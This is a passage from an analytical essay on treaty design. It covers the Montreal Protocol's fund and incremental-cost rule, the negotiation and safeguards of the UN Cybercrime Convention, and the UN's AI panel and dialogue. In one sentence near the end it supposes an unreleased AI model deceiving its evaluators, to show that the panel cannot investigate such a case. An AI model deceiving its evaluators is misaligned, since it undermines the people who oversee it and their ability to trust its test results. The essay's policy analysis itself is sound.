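At the end of the meeting, India's delegate said that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

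The first budget depended partly on their decision. The Fund would receive $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus up to $80 million, a third of the possible total, "when more countries become Parties". The text did not name China or India, but donors were clearly thinking of large countries. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. By December 1992, both countries had joined and a British minister was referring to a "US$240 million fund" (Hansard, 1992). Donors had avoided paying the full amount before the two countries they most wanted joined the treaty.

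The ten-year delay allowed more environmental damage. China's production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose in the mid-1990s as its economy grew, and by 1997 the country was a net exporter of halons, mainly to South-East Asia. The richer members had accepted some extra damage in the short term to limit much larger damage later.

### How the Fund stays narrow

The Fund may pay only the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the Protocol, according to UNEP's *Decision II/8*. An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends because of the treaty, minus any savings.

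Suppose a refrigerator factory has to stop using CFCs. New equipment and retraining cost $900,000, and a patent licence costs $100,000. The new coolant costs $150,000 a year more than the old one, and the Fund agrees to cover this for two years while the factory adjusts. The new machines also save $50,000 a year in electricity. The incremental cost is $900,000 plus $100,000 plus $300,000, minus $100,000 in electricity savings over the two years, or $1.2 million. If the owner also doubles the factory's size for another $2 million, the Fund pays nothing towards the expansion.

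The cost is "agreed" because the Fund's executive committee sets the criteria and checks the claims. Under the original rules in UNEP's *Annex IV*, the committee had to approve any project above $500,000, and applicants had to choose the most cost-effective option. The committee has seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. When all fourteen vote, it needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. This rule prevents recipients from turning the Fund into a general development budget and donors from cutting off projects by themselves.

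Members have rarely needed these voting rules. In July 2026, UNEP recorded a warning that a disputed seat on another committee might force the first vote in the Protocol's history.

Every three years, members decide how much money the Fund should receive, after an expert panel estimates what developing countries need to comply. Richer members owe shares based on the UN's scale of assessments. The Multilateral Fund lists budgets of $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for the next three years. Donors have provided more than $4 billion since 1991. China has been a major beneficiary. By May 1997, it had received almost $150 million of the $570 million the Fund had allocated, according to GAO's *International Environment*. In 2013, the Fund committed up to $385 million more to end China's production of one group of chemicals.

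The periodic review can also leave recipients short. *The phase continues* (Sharma 1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out for which it had expected about $2 billion from the Fund. For the latest replenishment, covering 2027 to 2029, the expert panel estimated needs of at least $1.2 billion, but members agreed on $695 million in November 2026. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that only $360 million of that is new money and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. The United States had argued that the previous replenishment, a record $965 million, was too high. The large carry-over partly supports that complaint, though a country can also be slow to spend because its officials and factories are not ready.

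The Protocol's list of chemicals also limits the Fund. Members can speed up the deadlines for a listed chemical without asking every parliament to ratify the change. In 1992 they used this process to move the end of CFC use in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. But adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

### Money, trade restrictions and substitutes

China and India stayed out at first, said what they wanted, and joined after getting much of it, which suggests that the money mattered. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) examines why the two countries ratified, and links the Protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the guidelines on technology transfer.

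But many developing countries joined the Protocol without waiting for the Fund. The Fund's first scale of contributions lists 23 existing members of the Protocol that owed nothing because they qualified for help, including Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria. Some of them may have expected that help would follow. Singapore, Panama and three other small countries had also joined, and they had to pay in. The Fund therefore cannot explain why developing countries in general joined, and the evidence for its influence comes mainly from the two large countries that had refused to join without it.

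Those countries also faced the threat of trade restrictions if they stayed out. From 1990 members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. Restrictions on goods such as refrigerators were to follow. China imported about 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, and most of the world's producers were in member countries, so staying out would soon have meant a shortage. India made its own CFCs and had less to fear from a supply ban, but its exporters stood to lose customers.

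The economist Scott Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Each country that joins leaves outsiders with fewer trading partners, which increases the pressure on them to join. Barrett argues that the payments mattered too, because the threat alone could have pushed poor countries into a treaty that left them worse off. The effects are hard to separate, since both countries joined after donors had promised the money and before the export ban began. The two measures probably reinforced each other, because the money addressed the complaint that the treaty was unfair and the approaching ban made it risky to hold out for more.

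Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped both the fund and the trade ban work. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, two years before the Fund existed. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits the treaty's expert panels, where engineers from industry worked out which uses could change and how quickly. The treaty also helped create the market for substitutes. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental policy institute, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in them. If substitutes had stayed scarce or expensive, a fund of $240 million would have covered far less of the cost of switching, and the trade ban would have seemed more like a way of punishing countries for being poor.

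### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers that gave up CFCs switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not damage ozone, but many trap hundreds or thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the Protocol cover HFCs, as The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) recounts. Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect in 2019. Full compliance could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

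This extended the Protocol's mandate from protecting ozone to limiting climate change. The two issues were substantively linked, because the Protocol's success had made HFCs common and the same factories and technicians would have to change again. Members made the change openly, through an amendment that each government had to ratify before it took on any duty to cut HFCs, whereas the World Bank relied on reinterpreting its founding text when it took up corruption. So far 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Algeria are among the 22 that have not.

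Members used the same inducements as before. Developing countries got longer deadlines and help from the Fund. India, for example, which ratified in 2021, must freeze its use of HFCs in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047. From 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with states that have not joined the amendment.

The Fund has seen some mission drift. In July 2026 the UN's industrial development agency, which runs many of the Fund's projects, described a "continued shift of the Protocol from ozone protection towards climate action", according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. But the projects it announced then included work in ten countries on HCFCs, the last large group of ozone-depleting coolants, alongside plans for HFCs in nine. There is little sign that climate work took money from the CFC phase-out, which was largely complete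 before the amendment. The risk is greater now because ozone and climate work must share a smaller replenishment.

Decisions that do not amend the treaty also put pressure on the Fund's limits, though less visibly. Members have taken such decisions on energy efficiency and on recovering old chemicals from discarded equipment. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that in 2025 members argued over whether the next replenishment should cover this work or only the cost of meeting binding limits. They compromised by asking the experts to consider every agreed decision but to base their method on compliance. Better air conditioners are useful, but each such addition makes "incremental cost" a little less precise.

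### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies likewise build the most capable AI systems. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the firm could sell the replacements, whereas some leading AI developers sell almost nothing except AI. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it at little cost, while each tonne of CFCs had to be made in a chemical plant.

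The availability of substitutes is a bigger difference. A household wants cold food and does not care which gas cools the refrigerator. But if the danger in an AI system comes from its general ability, a safer system that can do less is not a full replacement. Narrower models may be enough for translation or medical imaging, but if a government wants the strongest possible system for its army or economy, no fund could easily price what it would lose by accepting a weaker one.

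That also makes the incremental-cost rule difficult to copy. It works well for an incident reporting office, whose salaries and computers have a clear price. But a country with no frontier developer would bear almost no direct cost from accepting a limit on frontier training, so it would receive almost nothing under the Protocol's formula. It might reasonably request a national computing centre, but that would be development aid. China was a poor country in 1990, and donors could afford to cover its costs, but it is now one of the two leading AI powers.

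Measurement was also easier, because governments can count tonnes of a chemical and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Sampling has also revealed a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that governments report and those measured in the atmosphere, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Inspectors can count AI chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but they have no equivalent of air sampling to detect a secret training run. The computing power needed for a given ability also changes as methods improve, so a fixed list of the kind that kept the Fund narrow would soon need revising.

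## The UN Convention against Cybercrime: a crime treaty that grew

The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw eleven kinds of conduct, from hacking and online fraud to sharing images of child abuse, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Russia proposed the treaty against the wishes of most Western governments, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Negotiators rejected most of the crimes Russia wanted to add, but the treaty still reaches far beyond computer crime because it also covers electronic evidence of other serious offences, even those committed without a computer.

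### A narrow treaty or a wide one

"Cybercrime" can mean a crime against a computer or any crime that involves one. According to the La Prensa column *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*, lawyers call the first kind cyber-dependent and the second cyber-enabled. Ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until somebody pays, could not exist without computers. Fraud and drug dealing are old crimes that computers make easier. A treaty on attacks against computers has fairly clear limits, but one on every crime that involves a computer could cover most of a country's criminal law.

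A mostly narrow cybercrime treaty already existed, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Its core is five offences against computers and data, such as breaking into a system or intercepting private messages. It also covers computer forgery, computer fraud, child abuse images and copyright infringement. About 80 states have joined, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe. A country outside the Council of Europe can join only if the existing members unanimously agree to invite it.

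Russia never joined, although it belonged to the Council of Europe at the time. It had called the convention "too intrusive", according to the New York Sun opinion article *Will a United Nations Cybercrime Treaty Help Russia, Communist China, and Iran*. It objected especially to a clause that lets police obtain data stored abroad with the consent of the person who controls it, without asking the other country's government. India stayed out partly because it had taken no part in the drafting.

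Russia's alternative reflected a broader idea of security. Since 2000, Russia's official doctrine has treated harmful information as a threat to the state, and one stated aim was to prevent illegal "psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society", as quoted by Just Security. On that view, a cybercrime treaty should cover extremist posts as well as computer viruses.

In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to have a committee write a "comprehensive" convention. Russia sponsored the resolution with support from China and Iran, according to ISOC Live's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Negotiations* (2024). The United States and the European Union opposed it because they thought the Budapest Convention was enough and feared that a new treaty would legitimise censorship. Many developing countries instead wanted police training and a treaty they had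 helped to write.

### What the drafts added and dropped

After failing to stop the talks, Western states joined them. In 2021 the General Assembly decided that the committee should seek consensus but could otherwise settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. This threshold protected the states that had opposed the treaty, because the 79 votes in favor in 2019 were only 57% of those cast for or against, short of two-thirds.

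Russia's 2021 draft contained more than twenty offences, including extremism, incitement to subversive activities, the rehabilitation of Nazism, and trafficking in drugs and arms. The committee's first combined text, in late 2022, collected proposals from many governments and listed about thirty offences. Bannelier (2023) reports in *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* that delegates from over 150 states still disagreed about what "cybercrime" meant when they discussed the text in Vienna in January 2023. Several states also wanted to delete a clause on safeguards, according to IAPP's *UN cybercrime convention progresses despite member state disagreements*.

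The next draft, in mid-2023, dropped most of the offences covering online speech. After six sessions, delegates still had not reached consensus on any of the key issues, according to GI-TOC's *Endgame* (2024). The February 2024 session, which was meant to be the last, ended without a treaty, and the committee reconvened in New York on 29 July.

The final text kept all the Budapest offences except copyright infringement. It added three offences: grooming a child for sexual abuse, sharing someone's intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds of the other offences. Western governments could accept these because the conduct was already a crime in most of their countries, so both sides agreed to a treaty that covers more than hacking.

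Terrorism and trafficking remained in the treaty in a weaker form. One article requires states that have joined other UN crime treaties to make sure that the offences in those treaties are also crimes when someone commits them with a computer. The article also states that it creates no new offences.

The treaty's name reflects the compromise. The committee was originally asked to draft a comprehensive convention on "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", which was close to how Russia saw the subject. The adopted title uses "cybercrime", and its long subtitle refers to "certain crimes" committed with computers and to evidence of "serious crimes".

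### Evidence of any serious crime

Police often need evidence from abroad even when a crime has nothing to do with hacking. A murder suspect's messages may sit on a server in another country, and a formal request for them can take months or years (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, 2026). The Convention therefore sets up 24-hour contact points for urgent requests and lets a state ask another to preserve data before it disappears.

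Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of the eleven offences and of any "serious crime", which the Convention defines as an offence with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. The UN's convention on organised crime uses the same threshold, but its cooperation rules, unlike the cybercrime treaty's, generally also require a link to a criminal group and to more than one country.

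In a hypothetical case, a journalist in country X publishes leaked documents about a minister's bribes. Under X's law, insulting the state carries up to five years in prison. Investigators want her emails with her source, which a company stores in country Y.

Five years is above the threshold, so the offence counts as a serious crime. X asks Y to preserve the emails and then formally requests their contents. Y may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds for believing that X is punishing the journalist for her political opinions. But the treaty doesn't oblige Y to refuse on either ground. If Y has a similar law and friendly relations with X, the main obstacle to the request is the treaty's general rule on human rights, which no inspectorate enforces. If the maximum sentence had been three years, X could not have used this provision, though its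 parliament could raise the maximum to four.

The Budapest Convention has no four-year threshold. Its members can request electronic evidence of any criminal offence, so the UN treaty is formally narrower in this respect. The treaties differ more in who can make requests. Budapest members can keep out a government they distrust, while the UN treaty is open to every state, and North Korea has signed it. Western police forces also wanted broad access to foreign evidence, but accepting the same rule among many more governments carries different risks.

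### What developing countries obtained

Developing countries wanted training, laboratories and technology, and many wanted firm obligations on richer states to provide them. The treaty makes capacity building one of its three stated purposes, but the main promise is weak. Members must, "according to their capacity, consider affording one another" as much technical assistance as possible, including technology transfer on terms that both sides accept. Because the duty is only to consider giving help, a rich state could consider a request, decline it and still comply.

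Funding is equally uncertain. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the treaty's secretariat, will run an account for voluntary contributions. States that confiscate criminal proceeds may also consider paying part of the proceeds into this account. Donors to the ozone fund, by contrast, owe amounts that are assessed every three years.

The link is still substantive, because police must be able to preserve digital evidence before they can share it. Vietnam has used the treaty to seek practical help and is working with UNODC on a regional cybercrime centre in Hanoi, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). Access to evidence and a voice in writing the rules may have mattered more to other signatories. In arguing for ratification, The Jakarta Post stressed that foreign evidence requests are slow and that Indonesia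 helped draft the text. It also reported that Indonesia recorded about 5.5 billion cyberattacks in 2025 and lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling.

### Human rights safeguards and the votes on them

Western states had made safeguards a condition of accepting broad evidence sharing, and they obtained four main ones. Nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Police powers must respect proportionality and be subject to safeguards in domestic law, such as review by a judge where appropriate. A state need not transfer personal data if that would break its own data protection laws. It may also refuse requests that appear to target people for their politics, religion, race or sex.

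The weak point of the convention's safeguards is their reliance on domestic law. A country with independent courts will apply "judicial or other independent review" differently from one whose judges take orders from the government.

On 8 August 2024 the committee's chair, the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, announced that efforts to reach consensus had run their course. Iran then asked for seven votes, one of them jointly with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the results:

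| Text that Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the treaty to suppress human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Right to refuse requests that persecute people | 25 | 109 | 17 |
| The words "and without right" in the child abuse material offence | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Option to exclude written material or invented children from that offence | 51 | 94 | 10 |
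| The words "and without right" in the intimate images offence | 38 | 99 | 13 |
| Option to apply the intimate images offence to some people under 18 | 34 | 99 | 19 |

The first three votes were about general human rights safeguards, and the other four were about sexual material, where Iran and its allies wanted fewer exceptions. The phrase "without right" leaves room for lawful conduct, such as a police officer keeping abusive images as evidence. Deleting it drew more support than deleting the human rights clauses, which suggests that many governments treated the two subjects separately.

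The votes divided non-Western countries. Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Laos and South Africa voted to keep the ban on suppressing human rights, while Russia and India voted to delete it and China abstained. Western states needed developing countries to reach 102 votes, and some of those countries presumably wanted a treaty that rich states would join.

The committee then approved the whole text without a vote, as did the General Assembly on 24 December 2024. Iran signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, despite having lost every vote. Russia also signed that day, although according to The New York Sun it had complained that a draft was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards".

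### Who has signed and who has not

Seventy-two states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025 (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). By November 2026, 96 had signed, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (*Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе*, 2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and, since September 2026, India. About two-thirds of the European Union's members have signed (Propp, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 2026).

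The United States attended the ceremony in Hanoi but did not sign. The Record reported that the State Department said it "continues to review the treaty". Japan, South Korea, Italy, Mexico and Pakistan had not signed by late September 2026 either, judging by the lists in Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* and Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The American absence matters most in practice because American companies hold so much of the evidence that foreign police want.

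Signing the Convention does not yet bind a state to cooperate. The treaty takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had done so by early December 2026. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* quoted the Australian academic Carl Thayer as saying that the Convention could reach 40 ratifications before the signing period closed at the end of 2026, which now looks far too optimistic.

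The three ratifications also show that states can accept the package only in part. The law of the sea treaty banned reservations to stop states from choosing only the parts they liked. Under the cybercrime convention, Qatar has declared that it does not consider itself bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because they conflict with Islamic law, its own legislation and its values. Those articles contain three of the eleven offences. Azerbaijan used a narrower option in the text to punish hacking only if the hacker breaches security measures with dishonest intent. All three countries have refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty.

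India, Russia and China have never joined the Budapest Convention, so the UN treaty has attracted signatures that the narrower convention could not. But Russia signed even though the treaty left out most of the offences it had asked for. It may have been satisfied with an equal role in writing the rules and a rival to a European treaty it disliked. This is better evidence for the value of an open UN process than for adding crimes to a treaty.

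### The case against the treaty and the case for it

Human rights groups and technology companies make overlapping criticisms. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that a government can turn dissent into a serious crime by giving it a long prison sentence. They also thought the safeguards depended too heavily on domestic law. Companies worried about secret surveillance orders and about a clause that lets the authorities order a person who understands a system, such as a local employee in a repressive country, to help investigators search it.

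Security researchers also object that the treaty bans intentional access "without right", because they sometimes probe systems for flaws without the owner's permission. The treaty exempts tools for authorised testing from one offence, and a clause on prevention mentions researchers' legitimate work, but neither provision guarantees a defence to somebody who finds a dangerous flaw without permission. Members may require dishonest intent before they prosecute, as Azerbaijan has done, but they don't have to.

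FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from an American think tank, argues that Russia could use the treaty's terms to make the United States tolerate or even assist Russian repression. That danger is smaller than the memo suggests, because the treaty can't bind the United States unless it joins, and a party may refuse requests about conduct that its own law allows. The greater danger is that two governments will willingly help each other with repression, which an American refusal would not prevent.

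Defenders of the treaty point to the victims of cross-border crime. Ghada Waly, then head of UNODC, called its adoption a "major victory" for multilateralism and mentioned online child abuse, scams and money laundering, according to UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024). The European Union says the treaty will complement the Budapest Convention, but CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process* argues that it lacks Budapest's due process requirements. The two treaties' safeguards clauses are in fact similar, but many Budapest members are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, and the UN treaty has no comparable court.

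Another defence is that the negotiation stopped Russia from getting what it wanted. According to Lawfare, Russia succeeded politically when the UN adopted a treaty but was far less successful on substance. The list of offences supports that view, but the evidence provision supports it less, because a state can still seek foreign help with an extremism case if the offence carries a long enough sentence and the other government is willing.

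The Conference of the States Parties, which will oversee the treaty, has little power over such requests. It will review how members apply the treaty, but it cannot cancel a request or free a prisoner. Outside groups could tell the Conference about abuses, but in January 2026 delegates failed to agree on whether and how those groups could take part. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries (Anjum and Abdalla 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Under such a rule, a group that knew of the journalist's case might be unable to name country X.

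### A protocol for the rejected crimes

The resolution that adopted the Convention also required the committee to negotiate a further protocol, "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate". This probably made the compromise easier to accept, because governments that had failed to get more crimes included could try again. The first of two ten-day sessions is due to start in Vienna in January 2027.

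RAPSI reports that Russia wants the protocol to cover terrorism, extremism, mass disorder, the rehabilitation of Nazism, the unlawful use of AI, and trafficking in people, arms and drugs. Much of this list repeats Russia's 2021 draft. Russia has also proposed a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm and are committed through computers. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and to make advertising, payment and technical services potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using them.

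Some of the other proposals have a narrower purpose. Brazil, for example, has raised online violence against women and children. But Anjum and Abdalla argue that a serious harm does not by itself justify a new international offence, and that states should first show what existing law fails to cover. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union take a similar position. The United States calls the talks premature because the Convention is not yet in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

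The Convention gives the sceptics some protection. The Conference cannot consider adopting a protocol until at least 60 states have joined the Convention, and a protocol will bind only the states that accept it. Three states have ratified so far, so the rejected crimes are still a long way from becoming binding rules. But diplomats are already spending time preparing to widen a treaty that no government has yet used.

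### Dubai, where the membership split

In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and other telecommunication traffic. The ITU's leaders had promised to work by consensus. Russia and several Arab states wanted governments to have more control over the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty.

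The final text left out the most far-reaching proposals, but it added articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages (spam). An attached non-binding resolution encouraged a larger role for governments in internet matters. Western delegations feared that a rule on spam could justify inspecting the content of messages. Near the end, Iran called for a vote on a sentence about states' right of access to telecommunication services, and it passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign.

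Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The 55 that declined included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the members of the European Union. The older treaty still applied to them, so they lost little by refusing.

Iran also forced votes in New York in 2024, but there Western states were defending text already in the draft, and they won all seven. They had lost in Dubai, where the majority added text they opposed. The two-thirds rule in New York gave their opponents a reason to compromise, and the committee had more than two years of sessions to do so, while the Dubai conference lasted less than two weeks. Western governments also stood to gain from the cybercrime treaty, especially in child abuse cases, but saw little benefit in new telephone rules that mentioned the internet.

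Timing also explains part of the contrast. Delegations in Dubai had to decide whether to sign as soon as the conference ended. In the General Assembly, a government could let the cybercrime text pass without a vote and postpone that decision, as the United States did. By November 2026 the cybercrime convention had 96 signatures, not many more than in Dubai. The larger difference was that the signatories now included Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia.

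## AI at the United Nations: from the Global Digital Compact to the 2026 vote

Since 2024, UN members have created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on governing it, and have passed several resolutions. None of these is binding on governments or companies. An earlier UN negotiation, held from 2003 to 2005 over who should control the internet and who should pay to extend it, also produced a broad remit with weak powers.

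### The World Summit on the Information Society

The summit met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, and developing countries brought two main demands to it. The first concerned control of the internet's system of names, which ICANN, a non-profit company in California, managed under a contract with the US government. The US government had to approve any change to the master list of endings such as .com and .br, and Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted other governments to share that role. The second demand was for money to bring networks to poorer countries, and President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund to provide it.

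Governments settled neither question in Geneva and handed each to a study group. In mid-2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in the master list. The European Union then moved part of the way towards the critics. This isolated the United States but did not weaken it much, because the existing arrangement would continue if the talks failed and its opponents could change nothing without it.

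Negotiators reached a deal the night before the Tunis meeting opened. The deal created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. The forum had a very wide agenda and, in the words of the agreement, "no oversight function". The summit also welcomed the Digital Solidarity Fund, which had opened earlier that year on a voluntary basis and never raised much money.

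In 2016 the United States gave up its contract, but it passed the role to a mixed group of companies, engineers, users and governments, and the UN gained nothing. The General Assembly made the Forum permanent in December 2025. By then the Forum had spent two decades discussing almost every aspect of the internet without acquiring authority over any of them, which is evidence against the idea that a broad agenda turns into power on its own. The Forum also kept the United States participating, but it could not do anything the United States disliked.

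### How the Global Digital Compact changed

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on connectivity, the internet, data, human rights and AI. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and issued the first draft that April, then several revisions. Governments bargained in closed meetings, and the drafts don't show who asked for each change, so researchers have to infer the trades from the positions states took in public.

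The first draft of the Global Digital Compact set a goal of equitable international data governance. The final text changed this to "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches". The new wording drops "international", and "approaches" allows for many national systems that merely work together. That suits countries whose companies move data across borders under different laws. Developing countries that wanted common rules on who profits from data got a working group under an existing UN commission instead.

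An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a global fund for AI, but the Compact asks him only for a report on "innovative voluntary financing options". The Compact calls for technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms", which leaves the decision with whoever owns the technology. The 1982 seabed mining rules went much further by making transfer compulsory, a provision that developing countries won and Reagan fought. Rich states had no need to repeat that fight over the Compact.

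The final Compact kept human rights language but limited the spending attached to it. It acknowledges an advisory service on digital matters in the UN's human rights office, which can help only on request and with existing or voluntary funding. The AI objective also narrowed, from emerging technologies in general in the first draft to AI alone in the final text.

Broadly, Western governments kept the references to human rights and a role for companies and civil society. Developing countries got a long chapter on digital divides and a promise of two AI bodies, the panel and the dialogue, in which they would have equal standing. The Compact left the terms of both bodies for later.

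Russia tried to reopen the Pact on the day of adoption with an amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved to take no action on the amendment and won by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua were among the six states that sided with Russia. African governments had asked for more on finance and technology than they received, yet they protected the package from a government that often presents itself as their ally. This is some of the better evidence that they valued the Compact's breadth.

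### Two resolutions in 2024

During these talks, the two leading AI powers each sponsored a General Assembly resolution. Both resolutions are non-binding, cover only civilian uses, and passed without a vote.

The American text of March 2024 promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It calls on states not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encourages testing and safeguards throughout a system's life. The Biden administration gave it a title about sustainable development and added a long passage on helping poorer countries catch up. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it.

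The Chinese text followed in July and reversed the priorities. It is mainly about training, access and cooperation, with less on safety. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, explained that the gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. He also attacked American plans to restrict investment in China's AI sector. The United States co-sponsored the resolution even though it calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which reads naturally as a complaint about American export controls.

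Each government had used development to gather support for another goal, safety standards in one case and an argument against sanctions in the other. The links were tactical as defined earlier, although both texts also dealt with a real shortage of skills. The two votes show that everyone can agree to a broad text. But each sponsor could accept the other's additions without giving anything up, so the votes are weak evidence of what either would concede in a treaty.

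### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Member states took another eleven months to agree on terms for the two bodies the Compact had promised. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the result, again without a vote, on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They produce a yearly assessment and may add short briefs on particular subjects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) groups the resolution's aims under three headings: safe and trustworthy systems, fairness between countries, and openness, which includes open-source software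 and rules that work across borders.

Both sides could claim a gain, judging by the speeches recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said it had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a place for outside groups in the Dialogue. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" but kept its core priorities, above all capacity building and a real part in decisions.

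The resolution limits the powers of the Panel and the Dialogue. It excludes military uses of AI from their scope. The Panel may synthesise and assess existing research, but its reports must not prescribe policy, and it has no right to demand information from a company. If a developer's internal tests show that an unreleased model deceives its evaluators, the Panel can write about this only once the developer or somebody else chooses to reveal it. The Dialogue can discuss the finding but cannot send anyone to inspect the model.

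Leaving out military uses probably helped to secure agreement, because the states that most value military AI would have had more to fear from a body that studied it. States discussed military AI in other forums. In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a text on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States, which had voted for the 2024 text, joined Russia in opposing a similar one. It feared "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology, the Arms Control Association reported. Members have put off discussing the regulation of AI-based weapons until 2028, according to a Russian news report.

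The consensus on the Panel lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its forty members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the Panel went well beyond the UN's mandate, that the selection of its members had been opaque, and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Lederer notes in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* that the Panel includes two Americans and two Chinese experts, and that Ukraine abstained because one member is Russian.

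### What governments and campaigners asked for in Geneva

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, almost two years after the Compact. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Child protection stood out among the recurring themes. Governments can easily agree on it because few want to be seen opposing it, and it requires no decision about frontier training or who pays for data centres.

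The South Centre brought seven requests to the meeting. It wanted the fund, technology transfer and control over national data. It also asked the meeting to promote open-source AI, so that countries could adapt models to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier. It wanted regulations to be compatible but not uniform. It asked for a part in setting safety standards and evaluation methods, and for help building the ability to test and verify AI systems.

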